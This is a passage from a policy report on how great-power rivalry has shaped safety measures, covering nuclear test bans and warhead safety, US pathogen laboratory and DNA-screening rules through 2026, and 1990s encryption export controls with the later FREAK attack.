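The end of the Cold War solved most of these problems, though often not as the panel had recommended. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and withdrew nuclear artillery shells, few of which had the safer explosive. Mello (1995) concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retiring weapons and changing how they were handled had dealt with most of the panel's concerns. Mello wrote for a group that opposed more money for the weapons laboratories, but the review quotes Pentagon officials who agreed that the stockpile was getting safer because older weapons were leaving it.

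The W88 kept its ordinary explosive. Replacing it would have cost more than $3 billion, and the Navy saw no gain in safety. By 1995 Drell too thought redesigning the nuclear parts of warheads was not worth the harm to reliability and arms control. Engineers would have wanted nuclear tests of a new design, but the United States had stopped testing in 1992.

Safety therefore improved as rivalry eased, which fits the prediction for measures that hinder competition. But less rivalry did not create enough support for a costly redesign. It improved safety mostly by making the weapons less useful.

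### Fallout and baby teeth

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their early bombs in the open air. On 1 March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

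Smaller amounts of fallout spread around the world. The main worry was strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. It settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and ended up in children's bones. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and they eventually gathered about 300,000. Children born in 1963 had around 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

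People rarely organize against a harm spread as thinly as fallout, but this one reached their own children. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women marched or stopped work in protest. The three nuclear powers had paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. By the end of 1962 they had set off more explosive power in the air than in all previous years combined.

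### From the missile crisis to a treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and made them more willing to reach an agreement. Both had said they wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Kennedy wanted at least seven.

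The test ban treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Kennedy argued that the treaty would reduce fallout, slow the arms race and make it harder for more countries to get the bomb. But his administration also appealed to rivalry with the Soviet Union. McNamara told senators that the treaty would prolong America's technological lead because the United States had more experience of testing underground. Kennedy promised the military a vigorous underground testing programme and readiness to resume tests in the air. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

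The figures below combine the Arms Control Association's counts of tests with estimates of radiation by a United Nations scientific committee.

| | Up to the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | About 330, including 215 above ground or under water | About 700, all underground |
| Soviet tests | About 220, almost all above ground or under water | About 495, all underground |
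| Average yearly dose from fallout, worldwide | 0.11 millisieverts at its peak in 1963 | About 0.005 millisieverts by 2000 |

The peak dose was about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources, so the risk to any one person was tiny. But on the linear model that regulators use, giving that dose to 3.2 billion people for one year would eventually cause 3,200,000,000 × 0.00011 × 0.05 ≈ 18,000 cancer deaths. The dose in 2000 would cause about 800 in a population of the same size.

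The arms competition continued after the treaty. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year before it and about 24 a year between the treaty and 1992, and both sides developed missiles that carried several warheads. The historian Paul Boyer argued that the treaty even helped the competition by calming the public, since protest faded once fallout declined. If he was right, the treaty's success in reducing fallout weakened the movement that might have won a broader safety measure.

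### Why it has lasted

Tests in the air are hard to hide, so neither side had to trust the other or admit inspectors. American aircraft had discovered the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 by collecting its debris over the Pacific, and satellites soon made detection easier.

Both sides could also still develop almost any weapon they wanted by testing underground, which was the benefit that mattered most to them. A country that broke the treaty would have gained little and exposed its own people and everyone else to radioactive fallout. This partly fits Sears's theory that great powers act when they agree that a danger threatens everyone, though the two sides agreed only about the danger of fallout.

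The treaty also outlasted the argument that it would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up by the 1970s, so the treaty evidently had not preserved that lead for long, but nobody proposed resuming atmospheric tests for that reason. A safety measure can apparently win votes with a rivalry argument and last after that argument fails, provided that it is easy to keep and has other benefits.

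There were minor violations. Gas escaped from some underground tests, and a Soviet test in 1965 sent debris across the border. The two governments complained but stayed in the treaty. France and China never signed it but stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and 1980 respectively, so public and diplomatic pressure probably mattered as well as the treaty's terms.

Unlike the 1963 treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground explosions. Militaries value underground tests, and very small ones are difficult to detect. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. The great powers have instead relied on voluntary moratoriums.

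### The testing question returns

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). It was unclear what he meant. According to the Hoover Institution, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that the tests would not be nuclear explosions, but other officials later suggested that the United States would match Russian and Chinese tests.

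In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains why outsiders could not settle the matter. The international monitoring network had recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were far smaller than the explosions it is designed to detect, which are about 500 tons of TNT or more. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The State Department said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large cavity. In hard rock this can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

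*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's order on the ground that Russia and China have been testing. Experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) also appeal to rivalry, but they argue that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so China probably has more to learn from the next one. A government therefore can't decide whether to keep refraining from full tests on the basis of rivalry alone.

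The 1963 treaty has hardly figured in the discussion of renewed American testing. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that testing on an "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. An underground test would end the American moratorium but would not break the treaty unless radioactive debris crossed a border.

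By autumn the dispute had also led to work on detection. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, announced on 30 September that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to get better at spotting small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated the kind of muffled blast China is accused of, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. American officials had also been pressing China in confidential talks about suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire in *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

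Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that in October the administration was seeking reciprocal visits to US and Chinese nuclear sites. Visits to test sites could help with the problem that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to solve, but Russia would also have to be satisfied. Its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in mid-November that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to Moscow 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

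## Dangerous pathogens: laboratory rules after 2001 and the biotechnology race with China

A laboratory that grows dangerous microbes looks from the outside much like one that makes vaccines, so its work is harder for a rival to detect than a nuclear test, which leaves debris and tremors. Preventing laboratory accidents therefore depends mainly on each country's own rules. The American rules began in the 1970s as a precaution against accidents. After 2001 Congress added a much larger set aimed at terrorists, and since the Covid-19 pandemic politicians have increasingly connected pathogen research to competition with China.

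### Rules that loosened as the evidence came in

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put this *recombinant DNA* into E. coli, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to work out how to resume safely.

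The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned their ideas into guidelines that took effect on 23 June 1976. The guidelines governed NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). They banned a few kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of modified organisms. Other experiments required one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary bench practice to sealed rooms, depending on the danger. Riskier work also required bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Local committees checked that researchers followed the rules.

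NIH also paid for experiments to test whether the danger was real. In one, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into E. coli. Mice that swallowed the live bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus. Other researchers found that K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was bad at colonizing the human gut.

NIH then relaxed the guidelines step by step. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, took the proposed revisions on a trip to China in June 1978 and answered cables about them from Peking (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes the later steps. In early 1980, when about 80 percent of studies used K-12, NIH let many researchers notify a local committee without sending it the details. In November it lowered the physical containment requirements, and in July 1981 its advisory committee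 voted to exempt work with K-12.

NIH had other reasons to relax the rules, since researchers disliked the paperwork and a new industry was growing. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private companies but never did. But the experiments alone were a good reason to relax them, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA in the half-century since. The guidelines probably lost many requirements but little of their protection. They still apply to institutions that take NIH money, local committees still review experiments, and NIH is drafting a new version after considering more than 200 comments, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

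### How a rule about parcels became a security regime

In 1995 a member of a white supremacist group in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded the next year with a law that made laboratories register before sending or receiving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called *select agents*, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox. Laboratories that already had select agents but did not send or receive them did not have to register.

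In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. That October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which covered possession of select agents for the first time. It also barred "restricted persons" from working with them, including people with certain criminal records and visitors from designated countries (Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*). Reppy describes how the old rule on transfers expanded to require every laboratory that possessed a select agent to register. A second law completed the rules in June 2002. The FBI now checks everyone with access, laboratories keep detailed inventories, and federal inspectors visit.

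The laboratory rules adopted after 2001 are a case of both layering and securitization, but great-power rivalry had little to do with them. Congress was responding to terrorism, which most people in late 2001 assumed was foreign. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a rule against foreign visitors would not have prevented the attacks. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter vetting of people who work with the most dangerous agents, which at least addressed the risk from insiders.

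The rules remain in place even though terrorism, the fear that led to them, is no longer the main worry in Washington. The programme has trained inspectors, laboratories have organized their routines around it, and nobody in either party is seriously trying to abolish it.

### What the rules cost

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the two laws had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations before and after 2002, and used a less regulated bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for comparison. They found that more people were publishing more papers and more institutions were working together, although some collaborations with foreign scientists had suffered.

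But research had become much more expensive. Casman said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that each $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterwards, which raised the cost per paper from about $59,000 to about $333,000. The overall cost increase was roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act Have Measurable Impacts*.

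The laws can't account for all of that. NIH's budget for biodefence research grew from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion within three years. Much of any money that arrives that quickly goes into buildings and equipment, and newcomers take years to publish. The number of papers is also a poor measure of vaccine development. The study does show that a safety measure can heavily burden a field and still survive, at least when the same government is funding the field generously, as it was when scientists complained about this paperwork.

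### More laboratories, and 575 parcels of anthrax

The new money also paid for more laboratories where an accident could happen. Scientists handle most select agents at *biosafety level 3*, in rooms with controlled airflow and restricted entry, and the deadliest at level 4, where they wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. The number of level 3 laboratories registered to hold select agents grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that no agency was responsible for determining how many laboratories the country needed or their combined risk.

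If each laboratory had a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident each year, the 415 laboratories would have averaged about 0.8 serious accidents a year in total, and the 1,362 about 2.7. Each laboratory would have had to become more than three times as safe to keep the total risk the same.

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed anthrax spores with radiation and sent them to other laboratories, partly to test detectors meant to warn of an attack. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that the supposedly dead spores it had received could still grow. Investigators discovered that Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world since 2004. Nobody fell ill, but about 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Pentagon's reviewers found that its laboratories had no agreed, scientifically tested method for killing the spores or checking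 that they were dead.

Background checks and locked freezers couldn't have prevented the faulty shipments, because authorized staff sent them and thought they were following the rules. In early 2017 the select agent programme began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens. This improved accident prevention, but only after more than a decade of such shipments.

GAO reviewed the programme in October 2017 and found that its managers had never formally assessed which activities were the most dangerous, so inspectors might not be focusing on them. Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and checking inventories. A thief could take a tiny sample and grow more without changing the count. This fits the multitask model, because a missing vial is easy to detect and a sloppy procedure may go unnoticed for years.

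GAO also noted that the two agencies running the programme, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a branch of the Agriculture Department, owned some of the laboratories they inspected. The select agent rules have been kept, but their safety provisions have leaned towards preventing theft, even though some of the worst known failures were accidents.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

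In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature to help prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that such *gain-of-function* research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, could itself start a pandemic. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy for reviewing risky experiments on a list of 15 agents.

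Accidents soon strengthened the critics' case. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory may have exposed about 80 staff to live anthrax, and a few weeks later workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. That October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing the most dangerous proposals individually. NIH referred only a handful of projects for review over the next several years, which suggests either that few scientists wanted to do such work or that the framework defined it too narrowly.

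In 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate policies into one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

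The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a microbe or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or making a vaccine ineffective, if the result could seriously harm society. It covers any such agent, whereas the 2012 policy relied on a list. A new review body must first examine any experiment that could have such a result. Scientists who find that their work falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions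 that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

On paper these are the strictest American rules so far, and they slow American research at a time of intense rivalry with China. They had an obvious public campaign behind them, which may explain why they seem to contradict the prediction that rivalry weakens safety measures which slow research. Many Americans suspect that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Republicans had made gain-of-function research a political cause. The timing also fits a change of party, since Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace Biden's policy the day before it was due to take effect.

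Competition does affect some details of the rules. If an agency head considers a project "critical to national security", the review body can be asked to finish within 30 days instead of the usual 90-day target. The project's benefits still have to exceed its risks. However, reviewers will have less time for these projects, which are also harder for outsiders to check because the body's public reports leave out information that might compromise national security.

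The policy also prohibits federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", which, as written, would rule out even a study of butterflies in China. Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person that the government considers a concern. Some of this can be defended on safety grounds, because American officials can't readily inspect a Chinese laboratory, and NIH money had supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. But the ban doesn't stop a Chinese laboratory from doing a dangerous experiment with Chinese money, and it also blocks funding for research that poses no pandemic risk.

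The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded research. The White House acknowledged in it that stopping dangerous experiments everywhere would take a new law, and for now only encourages privately funded institutions to adopt similar reviews. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until they do so.

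### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wanted a dangerous virus might be able to build it instead of stealing it, because companies make DNA to order and mail it to customers. A careful company screens each order by comparing it with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that does it can lose business to one that doesn't.

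The government first recommended screening in 2010, as a voluntary practice. The industry then turned the advice into standards, and the government revised its guidance in 2023 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). President Biden's executive order on AI led the White House science office, OSTP, to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Executive Order 14292 also scrapped this framework and called for a replacement within 90 days.

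That replacement took 18 months. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs (DNA "letters") or more. The rules will be phased in over 340 days and fully apply from October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science* (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

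Other experts welcomed the policy but worried about what it leaves out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that someone could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers, and that customers without federal money aren't covered. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many DNA machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work but doesn't have enough money to do so.

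Even so, screening has returned under a president who cancelled his predecessor's version, which suggests that its support doesn't depend on one party. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, biosecurity incidents and industry support. Companies that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, makes the openly commercial argument that companies meeting American standards would gain an advantage, while those that refused would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

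In the formula used earlier, screening has a high safety value, slows the country only a little and may help it compete, so it should do well whether rivalry grows or eases. The industry's support has risks as well as benefits. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture. Large manufacturers might, for example, prefer a standard that small competitors can't afford, or one that rarely makes them turn away a customer. And if a Chinese company won foreign orders by not screening them, American manufacturers might want weaker rules.

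Only Congress can extend the duty to every customer. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). After the November policy, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, urged Congress to close the remaining gap (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

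### One recommendation in 49

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in a defence act and asked it how to preserve American dominance in the field. Its 11 commissioners include four members of Congress from both parties and Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the commission concluded that the United States had about three years to avoid falling permanently behind China. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years and summed up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

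The commission made 49 recommendations. Sorted by main purpose, they divide roughly as follows.

| Main purpose | Number | Examples | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | One body to oversee laboratory safety and DNA screening | Not law; a related bill was pending in August |
| Excluding or slowing China | 9 | Bans on certain Chinese suppliers, export controls, limits on data and investment | Supplier ban enacted in December 2025 |
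| Speed and national capacity | 39 | Simpler approvals, factories, research centres, training, work with allies | Pentagon office and strategy enacted; national coordination office still a bill in August |

Some items could go in more than one row. Two in the last group, on ethical principles for military biotechnology and on international norms, touch on safety. The count also makes the commission look more one-sided than it was. It left most of biodefence to another commission, and it favoured working on biosafety standards with other countries, "including China where prudent".

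The commission's only safety recommendation was also among its 18 top priorities. It suggested a new body that would license every level 3 and level 4 laboratory, enforce DNA screening, pay for safety research and let people report problems without fear of punishment. Such a reporting system might have uncovered Dugway's mistake years earlier. Although the report was written to help the United States win the biotechnology race with China, it contains one of the strongest laboratory safety proposals that any official American body has made recently.

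The commission wanted to put this body in the Commerce Department, partly because the department has "a culture of promoting innovation". That is uncomfortably similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's double role as promoter and regulator. The biotechnology commission would answer that the existing health and farming agencies treat safety as a side issue, and that a body in close contact with new technology would keep its rules up to date. It complained that the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening.

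### What Congress enacted

By 1 January 2026, 21 provisions reflecting the commission's advice had become law (NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026)). By August, the total had reached 26 and the White House had acted on nine recommendations, according to an NSCEB newsletter (2026). The 26 provisions did not include the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, the bipartisan bill closest to the safety recommendation.

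That is weak evidence that Congress cares only about speed. Even if the 26 provisions matched 26 different recommendations picked at random, the only safety recommendation would have had a 47 percent chance of being left out (23 ÷ 49). The commission's first recommendation, a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy, hadn't passed either. The defence act may be a better explanation. Congress passes it every year, so legislators attach other proposals to it, and it suits measures involving the military or China better than it suits laboratory licensing.

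The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office and write a strategy, as the commission had advised (Goodwin (2025)). It also promoted factories for biological products that the military needs, but provided no new money for the office (McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025)).

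The same act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, contained the BIOSECURE Act. It forbids federal agencies to buy equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", or to contract with firms that would use such equipment or services to carry out the contract. An earlier version nearly passed in the previous Congress but failed partly because of concerns that the targeted companies would have no fair chance to defend themselves (Morrison Foerster (2025)). That version named companies such as WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese manufacturer of drug ingredients. The final law instead requires the White House budget office to publish a list by 18 December 2026.

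American drug companies have the most to lose. In a 2024 industry survey cited by the commission, 79 percent of them relied on Chinese companies for at least part of their manufacturing. American and allied manufacturers could gain that business. Agencies can waive the ban for a year at a time, with one extension of 180 days (Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026)). According to BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025), the law was unlikely to change much, whereas Morrison Foerster thought the threat of losing federal money would make companies comply.

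The BIOSECURE Act may protect Americans' genetic data and make the supply of medicines less vulnerable to pressure from Beijing, but it does nothing about laboratory accidents. A company could comply with the Act by replacing a Chinese supplier with a less careful American one.

Defence acts can include safety rules, but usually in a form that suits the military. The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to develop a way to assess whether AI models create biological risks, and would bar it from buying models that fall short (NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026)). That could be useful because the Pentagon is a big customer, but it wouldn't bind anyone who sells only to the public.

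The commission described 2026 as its final year, so its safety proposal will soon need other advocates. DNA manufacturers may advocate for screening, because they want their competitors to follow the same rules. No comparable industry supports licensing high-containment laboratories, and the universities that would need the licences have good reason to dread more inspections.

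## Encryption: export controls that left the internet less secure

Encryption protects the public by keeping thieves and spies out of bank payments, medical records and private messages. During the Cold War and the 1990s, the American government limited exports of strong encryption so that it could keep reading foreign communications. In this case, rivalry gave the government a reason to weaken a safety measure.

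### Keys and munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits (ones and zeros), can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In January 1996 a student at MIT used one $83,000 computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but at the same speed it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

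American law classed encryption as a munition because armies and governments were almost its only customers after the Second World War. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a company needed a licence for each foreign customer, which could take months to get, and officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Whitfield Diffie helped invent the kind of cryptography that makes online shopping possible, but he and Susan Landau also worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

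The classification made less sense once businesses began sending valuable data between computers. Encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a military secret.

Intelligence officials knew they couldn't hold back encryption forever, but they wanted to delay its spread because they might not be able to read encrypted messages. Licensing also gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, a close look at products companies planned to sell.

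### Forty bits

In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A National Research Council committee found no technical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

Still, Diffie and Landau estimate that using 40-bit encryption for even a few percent of the world's messages would have seriously obstructed the agencies' work. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is hard if the text is encrypted.

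No law limited encryption inside the United States, but many Americans still got weak encryption because of the export controls. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with strong encryption, but its online version had only the weaker encryption allowed for export, because foreigners could download it. The online version was much more widely used in the United States than the boxed one. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and few wanted to maintain two versions of a product or tell foreign customers that theirs was the worse one. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for weakening encryption at home as for their effect abroad.

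The controls could even help foreign rivals. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied the company's files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

### What the agencies gained

The best argument for the controls is that they preserved useful intelligence. The committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Some foreign specialist products were also poor, including a British one that accepted single-character keys.

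Outsiders can't measure how valuable this intelligence was, because the agencies keep their successes secret. But the great powers were probably among the least affected, because they designed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were practically unbreakable. The controls must have worked mainly against smaller countries, companies and individuals. That weakens the argument that great-power rivalry justified the controls, although one could still defend them as a way to fight terrorism and crime.

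### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different approach, a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the 56-bit national standard. In return, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to calls. Clipper might have protected most people better than what they already had, as long as nobody stole or misused the stored keys.

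Few people bought it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could unlock, and criminals could choose another product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the feature that gave investigators access. That feature relied on a 16-bit checksum, so a computer could try all 65,536 possible values fairly quickly.

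### How the controls fell

Software companies, banks and civil liberties groups opposed the controls for different reasons. Software companies wanted foreign sales. Banks already had permission to export strong encryption for money transactions, but with online shopping, their customers needed it too. Civil liberties groups objected to government control over private conversation, and some took their case to court.

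The rules were awkward to defend in court. In 1994 officials let a cryptography textbook leave the country without a licence, but required one for a diskette containing the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech. Other courts had ruled for the government, and the appeals court later set its decision aside to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the rules changed first.

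The National Research Council's report, which Congress had requested, took a less radical position than the companies or the civil liberties groups did. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually, partly to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. It wanted 56-bit encryption to be easy to export and advised against aggressively promoting stored keys. The members with clearances also concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without classified information. That made it harder for officials to argue that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets.

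The government gave way over the next four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 56-bit encryption | A promise to add a way of recovering keys within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit encryption without that promise; stronger encryption for insurers, health care and online merchants | A one-time government review |
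| January 2000 | Encryption of any strength, to most buyers | A technical review; no exports to seven countries accused of supporting terrorism |

The end of the Cold War had weakened the original argument for the controls, but the growth of online commerce explains the timing of their loosening at least as well. In 1999 three House committees approved a bill to loosen the controls, but the agencies still had allies on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which approved much more restrictive versions. No version of the bill became law, and the administration relaxed the rules itself.

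The agencies kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists advance reviews of products, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies. The government also kept the looser policy after the terrorist attacks of 2001 (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*). By then companies had built strong encryption into ordinary products, and a return to weak keys would have hurt their customers immediately.

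### The weak keys that stayed behind

The rules of January 2000 removed the reason for weak encryption, but browsers and websites still supported it. They begin each secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method. In the 1990s engineers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to the list of choices, and they included these methods in a new standard for secure connections in 1999, when the controls were already collapsing. Website operators then left them switched on, because the usual advice was to support every method in case a visitor had old software.

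On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in Paris had discovered. It worked roughly like this:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker between them, for instance on a café's wireless network, changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
3. The website sends a weak 512-bit key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept a key it never asked for.
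4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything that passes.

The 512-bit key was weak for a public key, which has to be much longer than an ordinary message key because mathematical shortcuts exist for breaking it. Many servers also kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and use it against many visitors. Researchers spent about $100 to break the key of the NSA's public website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could insert content into the site but couldn't get into the agency's network.

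Green (2015) admitted in *Attack of the week* that cryptographers had assumed export-grade encryption was nearly extinct. Daily scans by the University of Michigan (2015) showed that it was not, and the vulnerable sites they listed included those of the US Senate and a large Chinese state bank. A second attack that spring, Logjam, used another export-grade method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) also measured its use.

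| | Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | Secure sites among the million most popular |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| FREAK, a week later | 6.5% | 8.5% |
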